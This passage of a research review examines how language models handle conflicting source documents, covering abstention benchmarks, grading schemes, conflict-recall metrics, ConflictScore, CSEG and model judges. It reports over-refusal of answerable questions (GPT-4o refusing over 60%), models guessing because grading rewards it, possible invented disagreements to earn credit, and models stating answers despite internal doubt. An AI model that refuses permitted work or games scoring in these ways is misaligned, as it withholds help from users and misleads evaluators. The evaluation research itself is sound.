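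The researchers measured refusals with an F1 score, which combines precision *P* (the share of a model's refusals that were correct) and recall *R* (the share of the 128 examples that it refused):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Without further training, none of the four openly available models tested scored above 0.429, even with the longest of three prompts, which stated the rule for refusing. The published rates imply that the best scorer, Qwen2.5-7B, refused 81 of the 128 examples it should have refused, but also about 169 of the 608 answerable ones, so roughly two thirds of its refusals were wrong. With the shortest prompt, no model refused more than two of the 128.

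Training made a large difference. After Mishra and colleagues taught the models to judge each document and name the type of conflict before answering, all of them scored at least 0.826 and wrongly refused only 3% to 9% of the answerable examples. The models are fairly small and date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores before this training are weak evidence about current systems.

The scores are also weak evidence of how models handle conflicting answers. In the 128 examples, the documents support no answer, whereas a question with two credible death tolls has more than one. Thirteen of the 128 also carry the label "conflicting opinions", but another 96 examples with that label are answerable. The expected response to those 96 presents both sides neutrally, so a refusal is an error. Mishra and colleagues write that a system that refuses whenever sources disagree "is no better" than one that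 ignores the differences between its sources.

Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, take the opposite position on contradictions. They altered answerable questions and their documents to introduce six kinds of flaw, such as missing information, false premises and contradictions. If a text gives a company's revenue as both $10 million and $12 million, the model should reply with a code meaning "refuse, contradictory". The code in effect flags the conflict, but the models had to choose between an answer and a refusal code, so they could not report the conflict in full.

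Refusing is easier to justify in the half of *RefusalBench* that uses single documents, because a document that contradicts itself may be unreliable, whereas two separate sources can disagree and both be credible. Even so, the refusal code omits the document's two revenue figures, $10 million and $12 million. A reader who had them could check the company's accounts and would know that revenue was probably near those figures.

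Across all six kinds of flaw, Claude Sonnet 4 did best on single documents, giving the correct refusal code in 73.0% of cases. With several documents, its score fell to 36.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 did best, with 47.4%. To get credit, a model had to refuse for the right reason, so a model that cited "missing information" when the text was contradictory got none.

GPT-4o was too cautious on single documents. It missed only 4.3% of the required refusals, but it refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. Those questions had minor flaws that Muhamed and colleagues expected a competent model to resolve. A model this cautious would probably also refuse when two sources differ only in rounding.

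### What abstention benchmarks can show

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is probably the largest test of abstention. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One example is how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, when the dog's weight isn't given. The questions fall into six groups: unknown answers, false premises, outdated knowledge, subjective questions, missing context and unclear intent. No group covers conflicting sources, though questions without a commonly agreed answer come close.

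Kirichenko and colleagues define abstention as not answering directly, which includes giving caveats or partial answers. Under this definition, "I don't know" and a response that reports two conflicting death tolls could both count as abstentions, so a high abstention score would not show that users had received the conflicting answers.

Larger models were barely better at abstaining than smaller ones, and additional training in reasoning made models worse at it. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, and they often gave a definite final answer even when their written reasoning expressed doubt. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly (2025)* similarly reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but often fail to abstain.

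Reasoning doesn't necessarily make models worse at reporting conflicts. With the default prompt in NatConfQA, four reasoning models presented an average of 58% of the conflicting pairs as conflicting, compared with 49% for four non-reasoning models. The comparison is rough because the two groups contain different models, and DeepSeek's reasoning model did slightly worse than its ordinary one. Still, it suggests that abstaining and reporting a conflict are separate skills that need to be tested separately.

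In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) studied what happens inside a model when it abstains because a question is ambiguous, it lacks the knowledge to answer, or the request is harmful. They wrote pairs of questions that differed only in whether one of these causes was present. For example, "When did the film Casino Royale come out?" is ambiguous, but adding "2006" makes it clear. They calculated a direction for each cause from the differences in internal activity, then added it to or subtracted it from the activity of a small model, Qwen3-4B.

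Adding a direction could increase justified abstentions, but it could also make the model decline questions it should have answered. Each direction also affected abstention for the other causes, which suggests that the different kinds of abstention partly share a mechanism. If abstention over conflicting sources involves the same mechanism, training a model to refuse more harmful requests could also make it refuse when it should report a disagreement. Itai and colleagues did not test conflicting sources, so this is a conjecture.

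### How grading rewards guessing

Models seldom abstain, possibly because most tests don't reward it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviewed influential evaluations and found that only one on the leaderboards it examined, WildBench, gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) develops the argument further.

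Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and an abstention both earn 0. If a model has probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns none, so the model should always guess. Kalai and colleagues propose giving *t* points for abstaining and stating this in the question. Guessing then has the higher expected score only if *p* > *t*. Deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error, with no credit for abstaining, has the same effect. With *t* = 0.75, for example, the deduction is 3 points.

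Their argument concerns questions with one correct answer, but it also helps explain omissions. If two death tolls seem equally likely and one of them is correct, a model that picks one has a 50% chance of being right (*p* = 0.5). The table shows its expected score under three grading schemes. The first two assume the grader treats a full report as an abstention, and the third is a hypothetical extension of Kalai and colleagues' proposal.

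| Response | Credit for correct answers only | 0.75 for any abstention | 0.75 for a refusal, 0.9 for a full report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks one answer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bare refusal | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Full report | 0 | 0.75 | 0.9 |

When only correct answers earn credit, omission is the best strategy. Credit for abstaining removes that incentive, but it doesn't reward a full report more than "I don't know". Only the third scheme, which gives 0.9 points for a full report, rewards the response that helps the user most. It would need a grader that can recognise a full report. It would also need a check that the conflict is real, because models could otherwise earn the points by inventing disagreements. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their division into correct answers, errors and abstentions is deliberately simple.

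One method for reducing errors has a model answer each question twice and abstain if its two answers are inconsistent. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, this lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, but its average score rose from 0.43 to 0.52 when a point was deducted for each error. The method works well when inconsistent answers are a sign of guessing. When documents conflict, though, a model might answer "20 million" once and "50 million" the next time because both figures were in the documents. Abstaining would then replace an omission with a refusal, even though the model had already produced both figures needed for a full answer.

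### What a refusal costs and when it is defensible

A bare refusal withholds what the sources agree on as well as the disputed figure. Both estimates for 1918 put the toll in the tens of millions, but a user who is told only "I cannot answer" doesn't learn that. The user also can't tell whether the sources conflict, contain no answer or touch on a subject that the model avoids. Someone who assumes that the model found nothing may search again and accept the first number that appears, without knowing that the sources disagree. Omission has the same result, except that the model chooses the number.

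Unlike the other three errors, refusals are usually obvious. A user who receives no answer knows to look elsewhere, and a refusal adds no false claim, so an occasional refusal is less dangerous than an invented reconciliation. However, a hurried reader may mistake an irrelevant reply for an answer, especially if it is long.

Refusing is clearly right when the documents support no answer. It can also be right when a program needs a single value and the evidence doesn't favour one. If a database has one field for the death toll, leaving it empty is better than storing 20 or 50 million at random, as long as the system records the conflict somewhere a person will see it.

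The hardest cases are those in which a wrong choice could cause serious harm. Suppose two leaflets give different maximum doses of a medicine for a child. It would be safer for the model to give both doses, say that they conflict, and tell the parent to use neither until a pharmacist has confirmed the correct amount. The model would still be refusing to recommend a dose. Saying only that the leaflets conflict and referring the parent to a pharmacist might reduce the risk that the parent picks one of the doses, but the parent may already have one of the leaflets at home and not realise that its dose is disputed.

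## Labelling and scoring responses: what each measure catches and misses

Anyone who has the question, the sources and the reference answers can label most responses by hand. Once the answers have passed the test for a real conflict, the labeller asks these questions in order and stops at the first "yes":

1. Does the response leave the question unanswered and use none of the reference answers? Then it is a refusal.
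2. Does it give the conflicting answers and make clear that they conflict? Then it is a reported conflict, or adjudication if it also prefers one answer for a stated reason.
3. Does it merge the conflicting answers into a mean, a range or a general statement? Then it is vague averaging.
4. Does it give the conflicting answers separately, as if they could all be true? Then it is false consensus.
5. Does it give only one of them? Then it is an omission.

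The order of the questions matters because some responses fit two categories. "Estimates range from 0.45 °C to 0.8 °C because the sources disagree" contains a range but also reports the conflict, so the second question has to come before the third. A labeller who began by looking for both values might label a plain "between 0.45 and 0.8 °C" as false consensus, because it contains both.

A few responses will get a no on all five questions. For example, "Global temperature has risen by 3 °C" gives a figure that is neither in the sources nor a blend of the two. This is an ordinary factual error, and putting it in one of the four categories would distort the counts. A response that says only that "the sources give conflicting figures" is labelled a refusal, though the labeller should note that it mentions the conflict.

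The annotator for NatConfQA's error analysis had no such order for the four categories. There was also no second annotator, so nobody knows how often two people would have agreed. Annotators can be consistent on similar work. Liu and colleagues cite a kappa of 0.85 between two people who sorted 125 model outputs by type of answer for AmbigDocs, a dataset of ambiguous questions. But those categories were different, so the figure can't be used to estimate agreement on NatConfQA.

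### Responses that need more than one label

One label per response works when a question has two answers. It can fail when a question has three, of which only two conflict. Nachshoni and colleagues mention the effects of aspartame, an artificial sweetener, as a subject on which sources may agree about some points and dispute others. Suppose the reference answers are:

- *a*₁: Aspartame raises the risk of cancer.
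- *a*₂: Aspartame does not raise the risk of cancer.
- *a*₃: Aspartame is harmful to people with phenylketonuria, a rare inherited disorder.

The first two conflict, and the third is compatible with both. Here are four responses, with the label that an annotator following the NatConfQA instructions would probably choose:

| Response | What is wrong | Likely label | Answer recall | Conflict recall |
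|---|---|---|---|---|
| It raises the risk of cancer and is harmful to people with phenylketonuria | Leaves out *a*₂ | Omission | 2/3 | 0/1 |
| Some sources link it to cancer, but others find no link | Leaves out *a*₃ | No error | 2/3 | 1/1 |
| It is harmful to people with phenylketonuria | Leaves out the whole dispute | Omission | 1/3 | 0/1 |
| Sources disagree about whether it causes cancer and whether it harms people with phenylketonuria | Presents *a*₃ as disputed | No error | 3/3 | 1/1 |

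The second response passes because it contrasts the two sides, but it omits the undisputed warning for people with phenylketonuria. The fourth response includes the warning but makes it look doubtful, and neither answer recall nor conflict recall would detect any problem.

Labelling each conflicting pair separately, then listing any complementary answers that are missing or wrongly disputed, avoids most of this. The earlier response about sea-level rise, "59 centimetres this century and several metres after that", would then get the label false consensus for the first pair and omission for the second.

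Labelling by pair wouldn't take much more work, because NatConfQA's conflicting instances have an average of 1.3 conflicting pairs, and every yes/no question has exactly one. Mixed questions, which have both conflicting and compatible answers, may also be the hardest for models. With the default prompt, eight models reported an average of 46% of the conflicting pairs on mixed open questions, compared with 53% on open questions where all the answers conflicted. The 90% confidence intervals overlap, so this is only modest evidence.

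### NatConfQA's four measures

Nachshoni and colleagues score responses with precision and recall, once for answers and once for conflicts. A model judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, first splits the response *y* into distinct answers *Â* = {*â*₁, …, *â*ₖ}. It also lists *Ĉ*, the pairs that the response presents as conflicting. Answer recall is the share of reference answers that appear in the response. The other three measures are:

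answer precision = (1/*k*) Σ *J*(*âᵢ*, *P*)

conflict recall = (1/|*C*|) Σ *K*(*aᵢ*, *aⱼ*, *y*), summed over the pairs in *C*

conflict precision = (1/|*Ĉ*|) Σ *K*(*âᵢ*, *âⱼ*, *P*), summed over the pairs in *Ĉ*

*J* is 1 if the judge finds the answer in the passages *P*, and *K* is 1 if the judge finds that the text presents the two answers as conflicting. Each is 0 otherwise. The precision measures use the passages instead of the reference answers because a passage can contain a valid answer that the annotators did not list.

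For the temperature question, with reference answers of 0.45 °C and 0.8 °C, the definitions give these scores:

| Response | Answer recall | Answer precision | Conflict recall | Conflict precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported conflict: "0.45 °C according to one source, but 0.8 °C according to another" | 2/2 | 2/2 | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| Omission: "0.8 °C" | 1/2 | 1/1 | 0/1 | Undefined |
| Mean: "about 0.6 °C" | 0/2 | 0/1 | 0/1 | Undefined |
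| Range: "between 0.45 and 0.8 °C" | 2/2 | 2/2, or 0/1 if the judge treats the range as one answer | 0/1 | Undefined |
| False consensus: "0.45 °C until 1945, and then 0.8 °C" | 2/2 | 2/2, if the judge drops the dates | 0/1 | Undefined |
| Refusal: "Global temperature is an important measure of the climate" | 0/2 | Undefined | 0/1 | Undefined |

Vague averaging can get the highest or the lowest possible answer recall, depending on its form. The range between two conflicting figures gets full recall because the judge's instructions accept an answer that appears "in any form (explicit or implicit)", while the mean gets none because it contains neither figure.

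Every error scores zero for conflict recall, so it is the best single measure of whether a response failed. It does not show the type of error, but answer recall for the same response helps identify it. A score of 1/2 points to an omission, 2/2 to a range or false consensus, and 0/2 to a mean, a general statement or a refusal.

Averages over many questions hide this pattern. Suppose one model always gives only one of the two reference answers, and another refuses half the time and gives a range the other half. Both have an average answer recall of 50% and a conflict recall of zero. Their published averages would be identical, but a table counting how often each combination of scores occurs could show the difference.

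Conflict precision is meant to penalise invented disagreements. In the aspartame example, the response that presents the warning about phenylketonuria as disputed would score 1/2, because only one of the two disputes it reports is in the passages. But Nachshoni and colleagues report conflict precision only for questions that have a real conflict. For the others, they report only answer recall, answer precision and a score combining the two, so invented disagreements there could go unnoticed.

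### Why the published conflict F1 is too high

Nachshoni and colleagues also calculate an F1 score for each question, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), from its precision *P* and recall *R*, and average the scores. With the default prompt, GPT-4o has an average conflict recall of 37.8% and an average conflict F1 of 67.2%, which cannot both be averages over all of the questions.

Precision is at most 1, so a question's F1 is at most 2*R*/(1 + *R*). This limit rises more slowly as *R* grows, which means that its average over many questions is never higher than its value at the average recall. For GPT-4o, the average F1 can therefore be no higher than

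2(0.378) / 1.378 ≈ 0.55

The average can be 67.2% only if it leaves out at least 18% of the questions, or about 50 of the 269. The same calculation gives an impossible F1 for six of the eight models.

Nachshoni and colleagues do not state which questions they left out. The most likely ones are those for which F1 is undefined. Conflict precision divides by the number of conflicts the response reports, which is zero for every error in the table above. F1 is also undefined when precision and recall are both zero. Scores from their human evaluation fit this explanation. With the conflict-aware prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an average conflict recall of 80.0% and precision of 93.3%, but its F1 was 100%. This is possible only if the F1 average excludes every question with imperfect recall or precision.

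If this is what happened, the F1 mostly describes how well a model did when it reported a conflict, and the worst failures, responses that miss every conflict, don't count. Leaving them out also changes the ranking. GPT-4o's F1 is slightly higher than those of Gemini 2.0 Flash (66.4%) and DeepSeek-R1 (66.9%), although both of those models reported far more of the conflicting pairs (54.7% and 50.6%) than GPT-4o did. Conflict recall is safer for comparing models. Counting F1 as zero when a response misses every conflict would also solve the problem.

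### Tests that accept only one answer

Many tests of factual reliability have one accepted answer per question. SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, is a widely used example. Its grader, a language model, marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The final score combines the share of all questions that the model answered correctly with the share of attempted questions that it answered correctly. For *c* correct answers and *a* attempts on *n* questions, this works out to

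score = 2*c* / (*n* + *a*)

A wrong answer therefore costs slightly more than no attempt, but only correct answers earn anything.

*SimpleQA Verified* uses the same scheme with clearer grading instructions. Suppose its accepted answer for the death toll of the 1918 influenza pandemic were 50 million, with a tolerance of 5%. Under its rules, the grades would probably be:

| Response | Probable grade |
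|---|---|
| Omission: "50 million" | Correct |
| Omission: "20 million" | Incorrect |
| Mean: "35 million" | Incorrect |
| Mean: "around 35 million" | Not attempted |
| Range: "between 20 and 50 million" | Not attempted |
| Plain list: "20 million and 50 million" | Incorrect or not attempted |
| Invented reconciliation: "20 million in the first year and 50 million in all" | Correct |
| Refusal: "I don't know" | Not attempted |
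| Reported conflict: "One source gives 20 million, but another gives 50 million" | Not attempted |
| Adjudication in favour of 50 million | Correct |

The word "around" can change the grade. In an example from the grading instructions, the accepted answer is 120,000. An answer of "100k" is incorrect, but "around 100k" counts as not attempted because it neither confirms nor contradicts the accepted answer. The invented reconciliation passes because it gives the accepted total as its answer, and the grader ignores extra information that doesn't contradict that total.

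A response that reports the conflict gets the same grade as "I don't know". A model therefore scores better by picking one answer than by reporting the conflict.

Without this rule, a model that didn't know the answer could list several guesses and get credit if one were right. The original instructions were less clear about hedged answers. When *SimpleQA Verified* graded the same responses ten times each, the grades for hedges and soft refusals were among the least consistent. Its new instructions require a response with several candidates to commit to one of them. The test measures what a model remembers without documents, so a model that lists several candidates is usually guessing. A model that has read two conflicting documents may list several because the documents disagree.

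Disputed questions are also a problem for the test itself, because they have no single answer to accept. *SimpleQA Verified* therefore checked 1,218 questions for conflicting sources. It removed 101 that were ambiguous or had sources pointing to different answers, then another 44 whose numerical answers differed by more than 5%. This left 1,073 questions, a reduction of 12%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 54.0% to 56.5% over these steps, though the paper also corrected some of the accepted answers at the same time.

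This makes *SimpleQA Verified* a better test of memory, but it also removes the questions on which the four errors could occur. Models with search tools score almost perfectly on it, which shows that they can find an undisputed fact but not how they respond when the pages they find disagree.

### ConflictScore

Liu and colleagues designed ConflictScore to catch claims that a model states with confidence even though some of its documents contradict them. A model judge splits the response into claims. For each claim, it labels every document by whether it supports the claim, contradicts it or is irrelevant. A claim is in conflict when at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it.

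The first of two scores, CS-C, is the share of claims that are in conflict. The second, CS-R, is the average over all claims of

|*D*⁻| / (|*D*⁺| + |*D*⁻|)

Lower scores are better for both CS-C and CS-R. In Liu and colleagues' main example, four of six claims are in conflict, so CS-C is 4/6, or 0.67; CS-R is 0.38. Another example has a single claim, that the internet protocol IPv6 is not fundamentally more secure than the older IPv4. One document supports it and five contradict it, so CS-C is 1 and CS-R is 5/6, or 0.83.

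On 2,293 claims from existing datasets, the judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, recognised 90% of the claims that were in conflict and 98% of those that were not. Many of its errors came from documents that argued both sides. For example, one passage about whether cats can read human emotions reported the views of experts on each side and ended sceptically. The judge counted the passage as contradicting a claim, but it was annotated as supporting that claim.

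Detecting a conflict between a claim and its documents is only part of scoring a response, however. Liu and colleagues did not test ConflictScore on ranges, means or refusals, but its rules suggest that it would often reward them:

- The omission "0.8 °C" has one document for it and one against. CS-C is 1 and CS-R is 0.5, so both scores catch it.
- The mean "0.6 °C" has two documents against it and none for it. Without a supporting document, it is not in conflict, so CS-C is 0, the best possible score. CS-R is 1, the worst.
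- The range "between 0.45 and 0.8 °C" would probably get 0 on both scores, because a document counts as supporting a claim if it supports any part of it.
- The general statement "temperatures have risen" gets 0 on both, since both documents support it.
- A refusal makes no claim that a document could contradict, so ConflictScore has nothing to penalise.

The rule about partial support allows a sentence such as "everyone should be vaccinated, except people with severe allergies" to count as supported by documents that cover only one half of it. The rule would also allow a range to count as supported. In a trial on 100 examples, a stricter version without the rule detected conflicts about as accurately (93%, compared with 92%), but documents might then no longer count as supporting a carefully qualified sentence.

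A response that reports the conflict can also score badly. The sentence "One source gives 0.45 °C, but another gives 0.8 °C" is supported by both documents if the judge treats it as one claim. If the judge splits it in two, each claim conflicts with one of the documents, and the response gets the same scores as an omission. A false consensus can get the same range of scores, so ConflictScore may not distinguish it from a reported conflict.

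This weakness complicates one of Liu and colleagues' main results. They had three models write short reports on 100 controversial subjects from documents that disagreed. Between 50% and 56% of the claims were in conflict, whether or not the prompt told the models to acknowledge disagreements. With the most detailed instructions, the share fell only from 51.3% to 50.2% for GPT-5.4 Mini and rose from 53.9% to 55.8% for Qwen3-32B. The models may have ignored the instructions. But those instructions also asked them to attribute statements to individual documents, and Liu and colleagues suggest this could have produced more one-sided claims for the judge to count. A person would need to read the reports to tell which explanation is right.

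ConflictScore also weights every document equally, so a response that correctly ignores one unreliable page gets the same CS-C as one that ignores a reliable page. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding weights for reliability.

### Missing, attributing and weighing a conflict

None of these measures checks whether a response tells the reader which source gives which answer, or whether it weighs the sources sensibly. The grading scheme in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, called CSEG, does both. It is a decision tree with six steps:

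1. Does the main claim cite a relevant document that exists?
2. Do at least two of the cited sources support it?
3. Does their support come from at least two independent origins?
4. If the retrieved sources conflict, does the response acknowledge it?
5. If so, does the response state which source supports which answer?
6. Does it weigh the sources by authority, date and consistency, or explain why it cannot decide?

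A response gets the number of the first step it fails, or 7 if it passes them all. When the sources agree, the fifth step instead checks whether the response summarises them accurately, and there is no sixth step.

The last three steps separate failures that conflict recall would score the same or miss. If the sources for the 1918 death toll conflict, "About 50 million people died" fails at step 4, assuming its citations passed the first three steps. "Some sources disagree about the total" fails at step 5 because it names no source. A response that attributes both figures correctly but prefers an outdated blog to an official history without giving a reason fails at step 6.

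Step 4 groups omission, vague averaging and false consensus, so CSEG does not show which of them occurred. A refusal makes no factual claim, so it would fail at step 1, along with claims that lack a citation. The early steps can also penalise a good response. If only two sources exist and they give different totals, a response could report the conflict correctly and still fail at step 2, because only one source supports each total.

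The researchers also used CSEG to train a model. They first trained a small judge, Qwen3-4B, to apply the six steps, which raised its accuracy on their benchmark from 38% to 84%. They then used its grades as the reward for training Qwen3-8B, which wrote answers from a fixed set of retrieved documents. On 512 questions, the average grade from a separate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rose from 2.83 before training to 4.19 afterwards, and the share of responses graded 5 or more rose from 19.1% to 40.2%.

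That is a large gain, but the distribution of grades suggests that most of it came from better citations:

| Grade | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1: no valid citation | 186 | 20 |
| 2: only one source | 42 | 4 |
| 3: no independent sources | 123 | 172 |
| 4: conflict missed | 63 | 110 |
| 5: poor attribution or summary | 53 | 123 |
| 6: poor weighing of sources | 20 | 33 |
| 7: passed every step | 25 | 50 |

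After training, the number of responses that failed because they missed a conflict rose from 63 to 110, partly because many more responses reached step 4. Of the responses that reached it, 39% of 161 missed a conflict before training and 35% of 316 did afterwards, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. The training clearly taught the model to cite its sources, but it is much less certain whether the model also learned to notice or admit disagreements. The experiment also doesn't show that the answers became more accurate, because the reward did not check facts.

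### How far to trust a model judge

All of these measures normally rely on a model judge, so their accuracy depends on the judge's. To check their judge, Nachshoni and colleagues had a person score 120 responses from o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by the same procedure. The person's scores and the judge's had correlations of 0.66 for answer recall, 0.62 for answer precision, 0.67 for conflict recall and 0.64 for conflict precision. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation in the person's scores that the judge's account for, which is only 38% to 45%. That may be enough to compare models over hundreds of questions, but it is a weak basis for deciding whether a particular response reported a conflict.

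A correlation also can't show whether a judge is too generous, because a judge that added 20 points to every human score would still correlate perfectly with those scores. In the human evaluation, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each presented 46.7% of the conflicting pairs as conflicting under the default prompt. The judge's figures for the full set of conflicting questions were 67.8% for o3 and 61.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The person scored far fewer responses, so some of the gap may be chance. But if the person's figures are closer to the truth, two of the best models left more than half of the conflicts unreported, rather than about a third.

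For WikiContradict, Hou and colleagues collected more than 3,500 human judgements of responses from five models. Human evaluation on this scale is expensive, so they also introduced an automatic judge.

Some judges agree closely with people, though usually on an easier task. *CoVer* (2026), which describes a system for checking claims against conflicting evidence, reports that GPT-5.5 matched human annotations in 97 of 100 cases when judging whether evidence supported the claims in an explanation. A response can give two well-supported figures without mentioning that they conflict, so accuracy on this task does not show that a judge can tell whether a response reports a conflict.

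A judge can also have high overall agreement with people and still miss every case of a rare error. If 10 of 100 responses show false consensus, a judge that accepts all ten but labels the other 90 correctly will agree with a person 90% of the time. The two judges for the CONFLICTS dataset each agreed with their own annotators about 90% of the time, yet they gave very different scores to versions of the same model. It would therefore be useful to compare the judge with people separately for each of the four errors and for reported conflicts.

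Judges may also respond to how an answer looks. When *ConflictRAG* removed the structured annotations from its system's answers, the share that the judge rated correct fell by 2.2% to 2.5%. The paper treats this as a possible preference for structured text. But some of the drop could be justified, since annotations about a conflict may contain information that the rest of the answer lacks.

Stronger judge models still need human checks. CSEG built its benchmark from 1,718 constructed examples that Gemini 3.1 Pro had graded as intended. Other leading models graded these examples independently, and human experts then discarded 332 (19%) whose verdicts they disagreed with. Models and experts already agreed on the remaining examples, so a judge's accuracy on this benchmark may overstate its accuracy on ordinary responses.

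Giving a judge more time to reason doesn't reliably improve its accuracy either. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy on the benchmark rose from 52% without reasoning to 76% with as much as it could use, but GPT-OSS-20B's fell from 53% at medium effort to 42% at high effort.

### Which measure catches which error

The table below assumes that the question has two conflicting answers, that a single-answer test accepts only one of them, and that the judge applies each rule correctly. "Support check" means a measure such as FActScore, which accepts a claim if any document supports it. "Caught" means that the response gets less than full marks, even if the measure cannot identify the error. The ConflictScore entries refer to CS-C.

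| Response | Answer recall | Conflict recall | Support check | Single-answer test | ConflictScore | CSEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Caught | Caught | Missed | Missed if it gives the accepted answer | Caught | Caught |
| Vague averaging: mean | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Vague averaging: range | Missed | Caught | Depends on the judge | Caught | Probably missed | Caught |
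| Vague averaging: general statement | Caught | Caught | Missed | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| False consensus: plain list | Missed | Caught | Missed | Caught | Depends on how the judge splits it | Caught |
| False consensus: invented reconciliation | Missed | Caught | Caught if the judge checks the invented link | Missed if it commits to the accepted answer | Depends on how the judge splits it | Caught |
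| Refusal | Caught | Caught | Missed | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Reported conflict | Full marks | Full marks | Full marks | Marked as not attempted | Full marks only if the judge keeps it as one claim | Full marks only if it passes the source checks and weighs the evidence |

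## Failing to notice a conflict and failing to report it

A model that answers "About 50 million people died" when another source gives 20 million may have missed the conflict, or it may have registered the conflict and left it out. A measure that reads only the response cannot tell these cases apart. There are at least three possible explanations:

- The model cannot tell that the answers conflict, for instance because one of them takes a calculation to find.
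- The model could tell if asked, but nothing in the task led it to compare the sources.
- The model registers the conflict while producing its response and doesn't mention it.

Here, "noticing" or "registering" a conflict means that the conflict affects the model's reasoning or internal activity, not that the model is aware of it.

Whether a model fails to notice conflicts or fails to report them matters to anyone deciding how far to rely on it. Instructing a model to point out conflicts can help only if it is able to find them. If a conflict appears in the model's written reasoning, a developer could use software to detect it and warn the user. A test that asks directly for contradictions may make a model look more reliable than its everyday answers are.

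The type of error is only weak evidence of its cause. A range or an invented reconciliation usually contains both figures, so the model must have found both, and "until 1945" reads like an attempt to make them fit. An omission or a refusal fits any of the explanations.

### Asking for an answer and asking for contradictions

WikiContradict provided early evidence that models can describe contradictions that their answers leave out. Hou and colleagues checked 261 of Wikipedia editors' contradiction tags, judged 130 valid, and based WikiContradict's 253 questions on those. Each question has two short passages and two answers. In 36% of the questions, the contradiction is implicit and the reader has to infer it, as with the number of survivors of the *Lusitania*.

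People graded the responses of five models to 48 of these questions. The table shows the results for two of the models, which now serve mainly as history:

| Task | GPT-4 | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the question from both passages | 6.3% correct | 10.4% correct |
| Do the same, with an instruction to consider conflicting information | 10.4% correct | 43.8% correct |
| Identify any contradiction relevant to the question | About 88% identified | 77% identified |
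| Check revised passages that no longer conflict | 44% confirmed as free of conflict | 48% confirmed as free of conflict |

Of the 48 questions, GPT-4 gave fully correct answers to 5 when told to take conflicts into account, and it identified the contradiction in about 42 when asked to. For at least 37 questions, it could therefore describe the contradiction but did not give a fully correct answer. An inability to detect contradictions can't explain most of its failures.

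However, the gap doesn't show that GPT-4 noticed 37 conflicts and failed to report them. With the instruction, 81.3% of its responses were graded partially correct, which covers both responses that omitted an answer and responses that gave both answers but favoured one. Hou and colleagues report that models typically relied on a single passage, but they don't say how many of the partially correct responses did so.

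They suggest that GPT-4 improved so little because it often answered from its own knowledge. The scores they cite only weakly support this. On one test with a single passage, the percentages correspond to 36 correct answers out of 41 for GPT-4 and 38 for each of the two best models.

Llama-3-70B's results suggest that both kinds of failure occur. With the instruction, its correct answers rose from 4 to 18 on the 30 questions with explicit contradictions, but only from 1 to 3 on those with implicit ones. The model could evidently report many obvious conflicts, but it may have missed most of those that required reasoning. An automatic judge found a similar difference across all 253 questions, marking 55.9% of answers correct on explicit contradictions and 28.3% on implicit ones. The judge was Llama-3-70B itself, although its grades for its own responses were close to human grades.

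### Invented conflicts

A model can also identify many contradictions just because it is quick to say that texts conflict. When Hou and colleagues revised the passages to remove the contradictions, GPT-4 confirmed only 44% of them as free of conflict and made up reasons why the rest conflicted. The five models could still use the revised passages to answer the questions, and did so correctly 85% to 87% of the time. But asking them to look for a contradiction often led them to find one that wasn't there.

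A rough correction shows how much this could inflate the 88%. Let *h* be the share of real conflicts that the model identifies, and *f* the share of conflict-free texts that it wrongly calls conflicting. Suppose the model truly detects a share *d* of the conflicts and calls the others conflicting at the rate *f*. Then

*h* = *d* + (1 − *d*)*f*, so *d* = (*h* − *f*) / (1 − *f*)

For GPT-4, *h* is 0.88 and *f* is 0.56, so *d* is about 0.73, compared with about 0.52 for Llama-3-70B. The correction is probably too severe, because a response counted as a success only if it also gave a reasonable explanation of the contradiction, and a lucky guess would seldom include one. Even so, 73% is far above the 10.4% of questions that GPT-4 answered correctly.

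False alarms would be a serious problem in a search assistant, because most questions don't have conflicting sources. If a quarter of questions do, roughly the share in QACC, then 250 out of 1,000 would have a conflict. A model with GPT-4's rates would flag 220 of those, but also 420 of the 750 without one, so about two thirds of its warnings would be false.

While preparing NatConfQA, Nachshoni and colleagues also observed that even top-performing models often marked conflicts where there were none, though they do not report a rate. Newer models may well produce fewer false alarms, but a high detection rate is hard to interpret without results for comparable texts that agree.

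### What an instruction to report conflicts changes

NatConfQA provides a broader test of whether an instruction helps. Nachshoni and colleagues gave eight models the same questions and passages with the default prompt and with the conflict-aware prompt. Conflict recall rose for every model:

| Model | Conflict recall, default prompt | Conflict recall, conflict-aware prompt | Change in answer recall, in points |
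|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.8 | 65.4 | +6.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 54.7 | 62.2 | +2.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.5 | 70.9 | +4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.0 | 70.7 | +4.4 |
| o3 | 67.8 | 84.4 | +7.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.8 | 79.7 | +3.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50.6 | 64.4 | −0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 50.3 | 59.3 | −3.3 |

The gains range from 7.5 to 27.6 points. On average, the models left 47% of the conflicts unreported with the default prompt and 30% with the conflict-aware prompt. The instruction therefore eliminated about a third of the omissions, and the models could evidently detect at least those conflicts. They may have failed to detect the rest, or detected them and still not reported them.

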